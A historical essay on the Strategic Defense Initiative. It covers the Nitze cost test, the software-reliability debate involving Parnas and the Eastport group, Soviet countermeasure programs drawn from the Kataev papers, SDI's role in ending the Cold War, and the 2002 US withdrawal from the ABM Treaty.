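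SDI's strongest supporters suspected that the tests were meant to kill the program, as Daniel Graham, a retired general who led the lobbying group High Frontier, charged. General William Burns, who had served on one of Nitze's negotiating teams, replied that they would kill only an early deployment of a system nobody yet understood. Nitze wrote in his memoir that American technology could not meet the cost test at the time, but that a breakthrough was possible and the prospect of one gave him leverage over Moscow. The arms-control analyst Michael Krepon argues in *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) that the tests let officials who wanted a treaty put cuts in nuclear weapons ahead of deploying defenses, in terms that their opponents could hardly reject.

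In the defense authorization act for fiscal 1986, Congress barred deployment unless the president certified that a system met the survivability and cost tests. The SDIO also accepted the tests, but by 1987 it described the cost test as being able to maintain a defense "more easily" than an opponent could defeat it, which is a looser standard than cost.

### The claim that the ratio had turned

The defense consultant Francis Hoeber argued in the Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* (1985) that new technology was already shifting the cost ratio in favor of defense. He conceded that the critics may have been right in the late 1960s, but said electronics had since become much cheaper. A basic computing element that cost about $10 in the late 1950s cost two thousandths of a cent by 1985. He argued that defenses would benefit most because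 they depended on computing and communications, while offensive missiles were a mature technology with little left to gain.

Hoeber also thought that Soviet countermeasures would be expensive. A missile that burned out faster would need more fuel and could carry fewer warheads, so the Soviet Union would have to build more missiles. It could not convert its large liquid-fueled SS-18s, and building a new force would take at least ten years.

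Hoeber then estimated the size of the advantage. If a defense stopped 90 percent of warheads, the Soviet Union would have to send eight to ten at each target, at 15 to 20 times the defender's cost. If the defense stopped half, it would need about three per target, at six times the cost or more. Hoeber gave no unit costs, but both results imply that a warhead cost about twice as much as defending a target. They also depend on the defender's cost staying the same no matter how many warheads arrive.

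That assumption is wrong for a defense that uses up interceptors. A defender that faces ten warheads instead of one needs about ten times as many interceptors to keep stopping 90 percent. If each interceptor costs half as much as a warhead and has a 0.9 chance of destroying it, the cost-exchange ratio, R, is 0.5. The defender still has a 2 to 1 advantage, but not 15 or 20 to 1. One convincing decoy per warhead raises R to 1 and eliminates the advantage.

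Hoeber's case was stronger for defenses inside the atmosphere, where light decoys burn up or fall behind. He cited a proposal by Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, to defend every Minuteman III silo for $3 billion to $5 billion, which would force the Soviet Union to aim four warheads at each silo instead of two. With 550 silos, the Soviet Union would need 1,100 more warheads, and the United States would spend $2.7 million to $4.5 million for each one. The Pentagon's 1964 figure for the cost of a reliable Soviet missile, $25 million, would be more than $80 million in 1985 dollars, or about $8 million per warhead on a missile carrying ten. On those figures, a silo defense passed Nitze's cost test. The Soviet Union could still have drawn the extra warheads from its existing stock, but only by taking them away from other targets.

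The claim was weakest for interceptors in orbit. Hoeber thought boost-phase defense could be very cost-effective because one hit can stop all of a missile's warheads, but he did not count the satellites that would be out of reach. The Eastport Study Group, a panel that advised the SDIO on computing, counted them in its *Summer Study 1985* (1985). The panel assumed that each weapon could reach targets 2,000 km away, so one satellite could cover about 2.5 percent of the Earth's surface. Only one interceptor in 40 would be within reach if the Soviet Union launched all its missiles from one place, and about one in ten if it launched them from an area 1,000 km by 2,000 km.

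Even these absentee ratios of 40 and 10 were favorable to the defense. To cover 2,000 km, an interceptor would have to average almost 7 km/s in five minutes or 11 km/s in three, even if it launched at the same moment as the missile. The Congressional Budget Office's 2026 estimate for Golden Dome implies an absentee ratio of about 390.

Cheaper electronics could not close that gap on their own. Contractors expected battle management, the computing that combines sensor data and assigns interceptors to targets, to account for less than 5 percent of the system's cost. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that some experts thought the main expense would be building hundreds or thousands of new, highly reliable spacecraft. Launching them would also be a major cost, and the SDIO's plans called for eventually cutting launch operating costs by 90 percent.

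Hoeber was right that countermeasures would have drawbacks for the Soviet Union. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that faster-burning missiles would carry less, which might leave fewer decoys for the defense to sort out. But the Soviet Union was already moving to solid-fueled missiles that burned faster, and a burn of 120 to 140 seconds would have greatly reduced what the orbiting rockets could hit. The first phase of the defense was unlikely to be complete before the end of the 1990s, so Soviet engineers had about the ten years that Hoeber thought they needed.

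The satellites were also cheap to attack. Hoeber expected them to shoot down anti-satellite rockets as easily as ICBMs, but the Office of Technology Assessment noted that the Soviet Union had deployed fast nuclear-armed interceptors around Moscow more than 15 years earlier and could probably adapt such weapons to attack satellites. A nuclear warhead would not have to hit a satellite directly, and decoys could exhaust the satellite's defenses. The first-phase satellites would also be too far apart to protect one another much. The SDIO replied that shielding, maneuvering, decoys and the ability to shoot back could together keep enough satellites working, but no satellite with these protections yet existed.

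In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that nobody knew how to calculate the cost-exchange ratio, let alone prove it to the Soviet Union. But it expected the first phase to give the Soviets a strong incentive to add missiles, warheads and countermeasures.

### Whether cost was the right test

Costlow objects to the test itself. He points out that the United States buys other weapons that cheaper ones can destroy, such as the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford, which cost about $13 billion. He argues that it should be willing to pay more to defend its own territory, its most important objective, and that nobody would regret stopping ten North Korean warheads just because the interceptors cost more than the missiles. Costlow would also see great value in a defense that could protect itself and stop 200 missiles, even if it failed the cost test.

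These are good reasons to think that a defense can be worth more than it costs. But Nitze's test was meant to determine whether a defense would set off a buildup. The Navy does not buy carriers to persuade other countries to stop making anti-ship missiles, whereas the Reagan administration wanted SDI to persuade the Soviet Union to give up nuclear missiles. Costlow says that the criteria for a weapon should follow from its purpose, and by that standard the cost test was right for SDI.

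His example of 200 missiles shows the difference. The Soviet Union had nearly 1,400 ICBMs, so a defense that could stop 200 would have mattered mainly after an American first strike, when 200 might have been most of what was left. That would have made the defense valuable to Washington and given Moscow a reason to offset it.

Costlow is more convincing when he argues that a rival may not know the true ratio. He adds that the rival may not want or be able to spend the money. The Office of Technology Assessment conceded part of this at the time, observing that Soviet leaders might ignore the ratio and improve their missiles as best they could. His argument also works better for a defense against a small nuclear state, which is meant to stop a few missiles and isn't expected to end an arms race.

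### Parnas and the Eastport group

Whatever its cost, the defense would depend on software that had to work in its first battle. In 1985 the SDIO set up a panel to advise on computing for battle management. One member, David Parnas, a computer scientist who had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft, resigned on June 28 and sent eight short essays with his letter. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argued that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the software.

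His starting point was that software differs from other engineering products. In a bridge or an analog circuit, a small change in the load causes a small change in behavior, so engineers can calculate what happens between the cases they test. Computer hardware is made of many copies of small parts that they can test completely. Software has too many possible states, with too little repetition among them, to be tested completely, and a tiny change in its input can lead to an entirely different result. In practice, programmers make software reliable by using it, finding the errors and fixing them.

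Parnas thought SDI would rule out this process. Programmers would have to make assumptions about the speed, shape and heat of Soviet warheads and decoys, and the Soviet Union could change these on the day of battle. The programmers would not know which satellites, sensors and communication links would survive an attack, or how many objects the computers would have to track, so they could not be sure that the system would meet the deadline for each calculation. They would also have to connect many kinds of sensors and weapons, each with its own complex software that might change independently.

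No one could test the SDI software realistically, because that would take something like a full Soviet attack. Parnas recalled programmers flying to Navy ships by helicopter to fix code, and debugging notes on the walls of Army trucks in Vietnam, but a nuclear war would be over too quickly for such repairs.

Parnas also expected little help from AI. The leading approach in 1985 was to interview human experts and turn their rules of thumb into a program. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence to the Strategic Defense Initiative's Battle Management*, a master's thesis written that year by Gozzo, an Air Force captain, evaluated such techniques. Hoeber had listed AI among the advances that would ease the software problem. Parnas thought rule-based programs were even less trustworthy than ordinary ones, because programmers kept adding rules for each new failure until nobody could predict what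 the program would do. For SDI there were also no experts to interview, since nobody could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight.

Another possible answer was to verify the software by mathematical proof. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft in the files of the Stanford AI researcher John McCarthy, argues that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. Parnas had already answered this kind of argument. The proofs he had seen covered programs of fewer than 500 lines. More importantly, a proof shows only that a program does what its specification requires, and nobody could write a specification for SDI that they knew to be right.

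The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport Study Group, reported in December 1985. It agreed with Parnas more than its conclusion suggests. It expected the software to contain errors, doubted that AI or program proofs would be enough, and thought the contractors' designs it had seen were too complex to build or test. Those designs aimed to give every part of the system the same complete picture of the battle.

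The panel proposed changing the design so that the software could be simpler. Satellites would work in small groups that shared data among themselves and could keep fighting if they lost contact with other groups. Commanders would still decide whether to activate the defense, and some coordination would remain, such as combining two sensors' views of the same missile, but the groups would not need an exact common record of every object. The panel found that tight coordination, which mainly keeps two weapons from firing at the same target, improved performance by only about 20 percent. Making up for its loss would take about a fifth more interceptors, a small increase compared with an absentee ratio of 10 or 40.

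Decentralized groups would also be easier to test. The United States had never tested its whole nuclear force at once, but it could trust the force because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's. If a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 percent of such missiles to work. The panel wanted a defense whose parts were similarly independent, so that tests of a few groups would predict how all would perform. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* similarly argues for many small computers with separate software.

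This was a good answer to Parnas on size and complexity, and on what happens when some of the satellites are lost. It was weaker on decoys, because a decoy that fools one group will probably fool the others running the same software. Tests of a single group would not reveal the problem unless the testers had guessed what the decoy would look like.

### The 1988 assessment

The advisory panel for the Office of Technology Assessment's study included Parnas and, from the other side of the dispute, Charles Seitz of the Eastport group. The agency concluded that the system had a significant probability of "catastrophic failure" the first time it fought a real war. It defined this as a drop in performance of at least 90 percent, so a defense built to stop 10,000 warheads would stop 1,000 or fewer.

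The finding was a judgment based on experience with other large programs, and the agency did not estimate the probability. The US long-distance telephone network, for example, had become highly dependable only after years of use and correction. A missile defense would not have years of use in which to be corrected, and an enemy would be trying to break it. Its programmers would also have to keep changing it as Soviet weapons changed, and changes to old, complex programs can eventually introduce more errors than they remove.

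SDIO officials replied that the United States had deployed Minuteman missiles and the Navy's Aegis air defense system without testing either as a whole. The comparison with Minuteman is weak because, as the Eastport group had pointed out, one missile can work whether or not the others do. Aegis is a closer match, but its crews could train against real aircraft and missiles and fix what went wrong. The Office of Technology Assessment made a better argument for the SDIO, which was that Soviet planners could not be certain the defense would fail, and that doubt might deter an attack. But the agency also thought Washington would be unwilling to rebuild its nuclear strategy around a defense it did not trust.

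A software failure in the Gulf War illustrated the problem on a small scale. On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery covering the area had been running for about 100 hours, longer than its designers expected. A rounding error in its clock had grown to a third of a second, so the radar looked for the missile in the wrong place. Israeli users had already reported the problem, and the corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the strike. The Army could fix Patriot during the war because the war lasted weeks, but in a Soviet attack there would have been less than an hour to correct an error.

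### What better programming would change

Several of Parnas's premises depend on people writing code by hand with the tools of 1985. He thought programmers made mistakes because they could not keep every possible sequence of events in mind, and that proofs could not handle programs of useful size. Better tools weaken both premises. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. Software that checks every connection between modules can also reduce the problems that arise when many parts change independently. Parnas's criticism of AI was mostly about hand-written rules, so it does not apply directly to programs that learn from data.

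His other premises do not depend on who writes the code. The enemy still chooses the decoys, the size and timing of the attack, and which satellites to destroy first. A program without coding errors can still fail if its designers expected the wrong decoys. A program that learns from data has the same problem, because its developers must supply examples of decoys that the enemy may never have shown. Simulations can cover many more cases than flight tests, but their results depend on the same guesses about what the enemy will do.

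Parnas's premise that nobody could repair the system in use holds only in part. He had human programmers in mind, and a computer might rewrite part of the software within minutes. It would then have to judge the change by what happened in the battle. That is possible in the boost phase, where a missile that keeps burning has plainly survived, but much harder in midcourse, where the defender may not know whether it destroyed a warhead or a decoy balloon.

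### Brilliant Pebbles and the end of SDI

In the late 1980s the SDIO turned to a much more decentralized design. Physicists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California proposed replacing the large satellites, each carrying multiple rockets, with thousands of small interceptors orbiting separately. Each of these "Brilliant Pebbles" would have its own sensors and computer and could find and ram a missile without detailed instructions from the ground. The SDIO adopted the idea in 1990. Using about 4,600 of these interceptors reduced the estimated cost of the first phase from about $69 billion to $55 billion. Thousands of small interceptors would also be harder to destroy than a few hundred large satellites.

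Brilliant Pebbles supported part of Hoeber's argument, since cheap, light electronics made the design possible. It also came closer than earlier plans to passing Nitze's cost test. Suppose a Soviet ICBM cost $50 million and the defender fired two interceptors at each one. With an absentee ratio of 10, the defense would pass if each interceptor cost less than $2.5 million over its lifetime, including launch. Planners hoped to build them for a little over $1 million each. But if the Soviet Union launched all its missiles from one small area, the absentee ratio would rise to 40 and the limit would fall to $625,000. Faster-burning missiles would lower it further. None of the three suborbital test flights between 1990 and 1992 produced an interception, so the tests did not settle the matter.

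In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush narrowed SDI's goal to defending against limited strikes of up to about 200 warheads, such as an accidental launch or an attack by a smaller state. The plan called for about 1,000 Brilliant Pebbles and 750 ground-based interceptors. The collapse of the Soviet Union that December removed much of the remaining case for a larger system. Congress favored a ground-based site and kept Brilliant Pebbles out of the initial deployment.

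Money had been a constraint throughout. In the Department of Defense's *Report to Congress on SDI 1986* (1986), Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger rejected the suggestion that $4.8 billion for fiscal 1987 was too ambitious, but Congress provided about $3.2 billion. Over nine budgets, from 1985 to 1993, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) received about $29 billion, which paid for a wide range of research. The SDIO's *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988) lists programs on sensors, interceptors, lasers and particle beams, as well as a test bed for simulating battles.

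The SDIO never deployed a defense of the United States because the technology was not ready and the reasons for hurrying disappeared. Even with full funding from Congress, the first phase could not have begun before about 1995. Space-based defenses would also have violated the ABM Treaty, and Congress refused to fund tests that the treaty's traditional interpretation did not allow. In May 1993 Les Aspin, President Bill Clinton's defense secretary, closed the SDIO and gave its work to a new office that focused on defense against shorter-range missiles. Research on ground-based interceptors continued and eventually led to the system now in Alaska and California.

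## How the Soviet Union responded to SDI

SDI's critics predicted that the Soviet Union would respond with more missiles and with ways around the defense. Since the United States never deployed SDI, the Soviet Union could respond only to American plans. The best evidence of what it did comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a missile engineer who joined the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee in 1974 and became deputy head of its defense industries department. These papers are the main source for Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017).

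The collection consists of official decisions, memos and notes that Soviet officials wrote for one another, and the Online Archive of California's *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* also lists diaries. However, the files are all Kataev's, and his department handled the arms industry, so they cover weapons programs more fully than the economy. Many of the technical estimates came from institutes that built missiles and wanted to keep building them. Podvig considers Soviet cost figures very unreliable and judges a program's size mainly by whether it produced hardware and flight tests.

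### Diplomacy first, 1983–1984

Soviet leaders condemned Reagan's speech within days, accusing the United States of trying to take away their ability to retaliate. In August 1983 they proposed a treaty banning weapons in space and stopped testing their own anti-satellite weapon. Podvig traces both steps mainly to earlier Soviet efforts to ban such weapons, so they are weak evidence of a reaction to SDI. The Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons development, scheduled about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, none related to SDI. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of laser and other beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

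Two space weapons did move forward in 1984. Skif, a project begun in 1976 to build a laser spacecraft that would attack satellites, still had no suitable laser, so the ministry in charge ordered a demonstration version. Podvig thinks it most likely did so because Energiya, the giant rocket meant to launch Skif, was nearly ready, although SDI probably made lobbying easier. The government approved Kontakt, an anti-satellite rocket carried by a fighter aircraft, two weeks after the second test of a similar American weapon. Kontakt was clearly a reaction to that weapon, which was not part of SDI.

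Soviet research funding may have increased sooner. The CIA's *Soviet SDI Response Options* (1987) includes a report that funding for "space defense" research rose fivefold in 1984. The agency added that research usually costs little compared with buying weapons.

### A Soviet version of SDI, 1985

On July 15, 1985, four months after Mikhail Gorbachev became general secretary, the Soviet leadership approved two large research programs that together resembled SDI. D-20 covered ground-based defenses, including new versions of the Moscow system, a mobile interceptor called S-550 for important sites, and Sambo, which would apparently protect a missile silo by firing metal rods at a warhead just before impact. SK-1000 covered space, including orbiting interceptors, space mines, Skif, and research on using beams to destroy missiles in flight.

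Much of this was older work under a new label. The government had first approved the next two Moscow systems in 1978. SK-1000 also included nearly every Soviet launcher and satellite project under way, including the Buran space shuttle and the Mir space station. Podvig thinks the arms industry probably bundled them with the anti-SDI work to make their funding more secure. Soviet leaders were also worried that summer by Washington's debate over whether to stop observing the SALT II limits.

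The decision's official aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed a multilayered defense, with no commitment to deploy anything. Podvig takes this stated aim from a memo that officials wrote after Washington questioned Soviet compliance with arms control agreements, so they had a reason to make the programs sound modest. A 1986 draft document from the Kataev collection, which Holloway published in *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*, suggests more ambition, at least for ground-based defenses. It lists plans to begin deploying Sambo and S-550 by 1995 and a new Moscow system by 2000. Its drafters did not expect full-scale deployment of space-based defenses until after 2010.

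Skif was one of the industry's top priorities. The leadership wanted a flight in 1986, so engineers built Skif-DM, an 80-ton mockup that carried a radar and a low-power laser for aiming but no laser weapon. By early 1987 the flight had become awkward for Gorbachev, who was campaigning against weapons in space. That February officials canceled the experiments in which the craft would have released targets and tracked them. The Energiya rocket launched Skif-DM on May 15, 1987, but a guidance fault kept the craft from reaching orbit. By September all work on Skif-DM's successor had stopped.

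Work on ground-based defenses also lost priority. By 1987 the Soviets had become much less optimistic about what the Moscow systems could do. The planned treaty on intermediate-range missiles would also remove the American Pershing II missiles in Europe, which those systems were supposed to intercept.

### Countermeasures, 1986–1987

On October 14, 1986, two days after Gorbachev's summit with Reagan at Reykjavik, the Politburo asked the military and the arms industry to speed up work on countermeasures to SDI. In July 1987 the military and industry presented two programs, which the leadership soon approved. Protivodeystviye ("counteraction") would help missiles get through a defense, and Kontseptsiya-R would attack the defense's satellites. Both drew on projects that had begun in 1984 or earlier.

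Some of the missile measures were meant to protect missiles during the boost phase. New engines would shorten the burn, and other changes would protect against lasers, which destroy a missile by heating its skin until it fails. A spinning missile spreads that heat around its body. If the beam is as wide as the missile, each point on the skin receives on average about a third (1/π) of the heat it would receive facing the beam directly, so the laser has to stay on target about three times as long. A layer of heat-absorbing material would further increase the time needed but add some weight.

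The most original idea was the "modular" missile. A standard SS-18 had one second stage carrying ten warheads, while the modular version would have eight second stages carrying one warhead each. Soviet analysts assumed that American rocket interceptors could not reach below about 120 to 150 km, so if the missile split up below that altitude, the interceptors could not hit it while it was still a single target.

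The analysts calculated what share of an SS-18's warheads would get past the space-based part of a US defense. Against interceptors alone, an improved standard SS-18 would get 13 to 16 percent of its warheads through, about 1.5 of its ten, and the modular version would get 70 to 75 percent through, nearly six of its eight. If the United States also had lasers in space, the shares would fall to 5 to 6 percent for the standard missile and 65 to 70 percent for the modular one.

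These figures assumed a far better American defense than the Office of Technology Assessment expected from SDI's first phase. By the designers' own figures, the modular design would also have cut the SS-18's payload by more than a quarter, from 8,740 kg to 6,400 kg, although Podvig writes that the design would not have significantly reduced the payload. The missile's launch weight would have stayed the same, so it could probably have used the existing silos.

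The modular missile would have hurt the defender most through the absentee ratio, the number of interceptors needed in orbit for each one in range. With two shots per target and a ratio of 10, the Eastport group's lower figure, the defender would need 20 more interceptors in orbit for each additional ordinary SS-18 and 160 more for each additional modular one.

For the later phases of flight, Protivodeystviye included decoys, maneuvering warheads and gliding re-entry vehicles. The main glider project was Albatros, which the government approved in February 1987. A rocket would release a vehicle that flew mostly within the atmosphere, where it would be harder to detect and intercept. Its designers presented it as a way to beat SDI, but they also wanted an ICBM project, because theirs was the only Soviet missile bureau with no ICBM in development.

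Kontseptsiya-R combined Kontakt; IS-MU, an upgrade of the existing IS anti-satellite weapon; and a non-nuclear interceptor that would let the Moscow missile defense attack satellites in low orbits. Naryad-V, a similar weapon in SK-1000, would use SS-19 missiles to reach satellites as high as 35,000 km.

Soviet officials estimated that Kontseptsiya-R would cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000. The second comparison is misleading because SK-1000 included most of the Soviet space program. These figures are not cost-exchange ratios, because they exclude the missile countermeasures and do not compare Soviet costs with American ones. They do show why officials would prefer attacking SDI's satellites to copying the system.

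### What the Soviet Union actually built

| Project | Purpose | Origin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-135 | Missile defense of Moscow | Approved 1978 | Entered experimental service in December 1989 |
| Skif | Laser spacecraft to attack satellites | 1976 | Mockup failed to reach orbit in May 1987; work stopped that year |
| Kontakt | Anti-satellite rocket on a fighter | 1984 | Interceptor never flew; probably ended soon after 1991 |
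| IS-MU | Improved anti-satellite interceptor | By 1984 | In service from April 1991 to August 1993 |
| Naryad-V | Anti-satellite interceptor on the SS-19 | 1985 | One suborbital test in November 1990 |
| Modular SS-18 and SS-24 | Several second stages per missile | About 1987 | Design study only |
| Albatros | Missile with a glide vehicle | 1987 | Missile canceled in 1989; glider first flew in 1990 |

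The Soviet Union did not deploy any of the Protivodeystviye countermeasures. Planners intended them for use if the Soviet Union and the United States failed to agree on cuts in offensive weapons or if the United States left the ABM Treaty. A January 1987 memo described four possible futures, depending on whether the treaty survived and whether both sides cut their forces by half. The treaty outlasted the Soviet Union, so planners never had to use the countermeasures.

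Podvig argues that Protivodeystviye fitted the response to SDI into the existing schedule of Soviet weapons production. The armed forces had begun a round of missile modernization in about 1983 and did not expect the next generation until the mid-1990s. The CIA independently reached a similar conclusion in November 1987. It had seen no major new weapons purchases in response to SDI and thought Soviet planners believed they could wait until the 1991–95 five-year plan. It estimated that a modified weapon could enter service three to five years after work began, but that a completely new one would not appear until after 2000.

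This record supports part of the action-reaction claim. SDI led the Soviet government to fund research and designs that would have made little sense without an American defense, above all the modular missile. It did not cause a Soviet buildup in the 1980s. The case can't show whether one would have followed, because SDI shrank and the Soviet Union collapsed before the next production cycle. Podvig thinks that without arms control the two countries would have entered a new round of the arms race, with better missiles and anti-satellite weapons, even if SDI's technology had failed.

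The arms industry's interests also influenced which projects survived. In 1989 and 1990 the Foreign Ministry tried several times to end the IS-MU anti-satellite weapon to strengthen its hand in negotiations. The industry replied that the country would need the weapon to use against American missile defense satellites or as a bargaining chip, and it won. Russia flew the Albatros glider again in 2004, after the threat that had justified it had passed, and eventually turned it into the Avangard glide vehicle.

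### SDI and the arms talks

Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in late 1983 over new American missiles in Europe and agreed a year later to return. Some American accounts credit SDI for their return, because Moscow insisted that the talks cover space weapons. Podvig finds no support for this in the documents. Soviet officials had long believed that neither side could cut its missiles unless both limited defenses, and they did not soften their positions on missiles to get limits on SDI.

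The papers Holloway published show why the Soviets took SDI seriously. Soviet analysts estimated that by 2010–2020 a multilayered American defense could in theory stop about 99 percent of warheads, but noted that a realistic estimate would have to include Soviet countermeasures. They also thought the Soviet Union was four to five years behind in space-based defense research, partly because of weaker computers and sensors. They wanted the ABM Treaty to stay in force for at least ten years to "gain time" for Soviet defenses and countermeasures.

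Soviet leaders also feared that SDI would be used to attack. *The strategic offense initiative?* (Westwick, 2008) argues that historians have paid too little attention to this fear. A laser strong enough to burn through a rising missile might also hit targets on the ground, with almost no warning. Gorbachev told Reagan in a letter of June 1985 that the United States was really developing a new offensive weapon. American scientists who studied the question for the State Department in 1986 agreed that such attacks were feasible but thought nuclear weapons would be much more effective. The fear had more basis for beam weapons than for the later Brilliant Pebbles, which could not strike the ground. To the extent that this fear drove Soviet policy, Moscow was reacting to a possible first-strike weapon as well as to a missile defense.

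At the Geneva summit in November 1985, Gorbachev failed to persuade Reagan to limit SDI. At Reykjavik the following October, he offered to halve strategic weapons and eliminate intermediate-range missiles in Europe if both sides kept to the ABM Treaty for ten years and confined research on space defenses to the laboratory. The two leaders then discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons. Reagan offered to share SDI technology but would not accept the laboratory limit, and the talks ended without an agreement.

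Podvig concludes that SDI was an obstacle to arms control. Reykjavik is the best evidence for that, but the loss there is easy to overstate. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) describes notes of a Politburo meeting on October 30, less than three weeks later, at which Gorbachev and his foreign minister discussed allowing tests in the air and at ground sites, though not in space. The American military also had objections. Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, later sent him a Joint Chiefs of Staff study on eliminating ballistic missiles by 1996. According to Carlucci's *Elimination of Ballistic Missiles*, the Chiefs found that the United States could avoid either added risk or added cost, but not both. Their recommended plan cost about $390 billion more than the budget allowed.

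In early 1987 Gorbachev stopped making a treaty on intermediate-range missiles depend on limits to SDI. He and Reagan signed the treaty that December in Washington, where Gorbachev said of SDI, "I think you're wasting money. I don't think it will work." Many accounts credit the change in position to the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had returned from internal exile in December 1986 and criticized the link at a Moscow forum in February. Westwick doubts that one speech could have changed Soviet policy. Podvig argues that Soviet leaders no longer needed a ban on SDI before cutting missiles because the countermeasure programs had given them a detailed plan, using mostly proven technology, for restoring their ability to retaliate if the United States went ahead.

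The dates only partly fit this explanation. Gorbachev dropped the link months before the Defense Council received the two programs in July 1987. But the January memo on possible futures shows that planners were already working out responses, and skeptical scientists had been advising him for years. The programs therefore better explain his confidence at the Washington summit in December than his first concession.

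Soviet leaders also gave up, in stages, the link between cuts in long-range missiles and limits on SDI. They kept it until 1989, and by then Washington had reduced its own commitment to the program. Westwick adds that Gorbachev had more freedom to change policy after he removed opponents from the Defense Ministry in 1987 and reshaped the Politburo in 1988.

### Did SDI help end the Cold War?

The historian John Lewis Gaddis wrote that SDI "may well have pushed" Soviet leaders "over the edge." On this view, Moscow realized that it could not afford a contest in advanced technology and had to reform at home and make concessions abroad. The strongest evidence is what Gorbachev told the Politburo days before Reykjavik. According to notes by his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, he said that without an agreement the country would face "an arms race that is beyond our strength," and that it was already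 near the limit of what it could do. American officials saw the same concern, and one paper in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1* lists stopping SDI as one of Gorbachev's two main arms control goals.

The CIA estimated that building enough new ICBMs to overwhelm a defense would cost the Soviet Union about 73 billion 1982 rubles over ten years, twice what the agency otherwise expected it to spend on those missiles. The agency put the cost of a nationwide Soviet defense with 3,200 interceptors at about 50 billion, more than the country had spent on all strategic defense equipment in the previous decade. Either program would also have competed for the microelectronics and modern machinery that Gorbachev needed to revive civilian industry.

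The Soviet Union's response to SDI was limited. The CIA thought that such a response, with somewhat more missiles and anti-satellite weapons, would have only a modest effect on the economy. It estimated that a few hundred ground-based anti-satellite interceptors would cost less than 10 billion rubles. Podvig's evidence suggests that actual spending was even lower. The expensive projects, such as the Moscow missile defense system and the Energiya rocket, predated SDI, and most of the others remained on paper. He concludes that the response probably put no measurable strain on the economy.

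That answers the claim that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union, but not the claim that Gorbachev feared a future arms race. Podvig adds that shifting money from the military to the civilian economy did not become a prominent topic in internal discussions until about 1988, after the main decisions on SDI. His evidence is Kataev's notes on meetings, which mostly reflect the arms industry's business. Chernyaev's Politburo notes show that Soviet leaders had this fear by October 1986. They also show that Gorbachev worried about the arms race as a whole, which had been a heavy burden long before 1983.

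Participants' later accounts do not settle the question. Velikhov called the idea that SDI mattered to the Soviet collapse a "historic injustice," and the space scientist Roald Sagdeev called it "nonsense," but both had argued against SDI at the time. The Russian foreign policy specialist Genrikh Trofimenko claimed that 99 percent of Russians believed SDI had won the Cold War for the United States, but his figure is an impression of what Russians believed, not an account of why their leaders acted.

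Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, argues instead that Gorbachev wanted to keep SDI in the laboratory largely because he feared his own arms industry. In *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, he writes that the industry was preparing to launch Skif-DM and would use any American test to demand more money. Podvig also finds that Soviet leaders doubted they could control the industry. But Gorbachev let the launch go ahead seven months after Reykjavik, which is hard to explain if his main concern there had been to stop it.

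Lazzari (2008) concludes in *The Strategic Defense Initiative and the End of the Cold War* that SDI gave Gorbachev a strong reason to negotiate but mattered less than the economic crisis, domestic politics and other Western policies. Lazzari judges that Gorbachev would probably have tried to end the Cold War without it. Gorbachev's actions after 1987 support this. If fear of SDI had been driving his concessions, they should have slowed once he was telling Reagan that the program was a waste of money, but in 1988 he announced large cuts in Soviet forces in Europe without asking for anything in return.

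## The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and Russia's new weapons

Soviet planners had held their countermeasures to SDI in reserve in case the United States left the ABM Treaty. On December 13, 2001, President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice the treaty required, and the withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002.

### Leaving the treaty

Bush argued that the treaty was made for a rivalry that had ended. He described the threat as a handful of missiles from a state such as North Korea or Iran, or from terrorists. In July 1998, a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld, who later became Bush's defense secretary, had warned Congress that such a state could build an ICBM within about five years of deciding to. The next month, North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. Moric (2025) adds in *Dome of Delusion* that the attacks of September 11, 2001 gave these worries political momentum.

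The ABM Treaty prohibited even a small national missile defense. It allowed 100 interceptors, more than twice as many as the United States has since put in silos, but it banned defending all 50 states and testing ship-based interceptors against long-range missiles. Bush wanted to do both.

Supporters of withdrawal expected Russia to do little in response, since it had thousands of warheads and the planned defense could stop only a few. Russian President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Critics such as Senator Joseph Biden, who then chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, warned of a new arms race, especially with China.

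At first, the United States and Russia agreed to deploy fewer warheads rather than more. On May 24, 2002, three weeks before the withdrawal took effect, Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. START II, which their predecessors had signed in 1993, would have allowed 3,000 to 3,500. But the Moscow Treaty had no inspections of its own, did not require either side to destroy anything, and expired on the day its limits took effect. Putin had offered to go down to 1,500 in November 2000, before Bush took office, because Soviet-built missiles were wearing out faster than Russia could replace them. Russia's agreement to low limits is therefore poor evidence that it did not mind the withdrawal, since it probably could not have sustained a buildup in 2002.

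Russia responded directly to the US withdrawal by abandoning START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead but never entered into force. The Russian parliament had approved START II in 2000 on the condition that the United States stay in the ABM Treaty. On June 14, 2002, the day after the withdrawal, Moscow declared itself no longer bound by START II. Russia gave up little by doing so. Many Russian officers disliked the treaty because it would have forced them to scrap the ten-warhead SS-18 and build hundreds of new single-warhead missiles to keep up with the United States.

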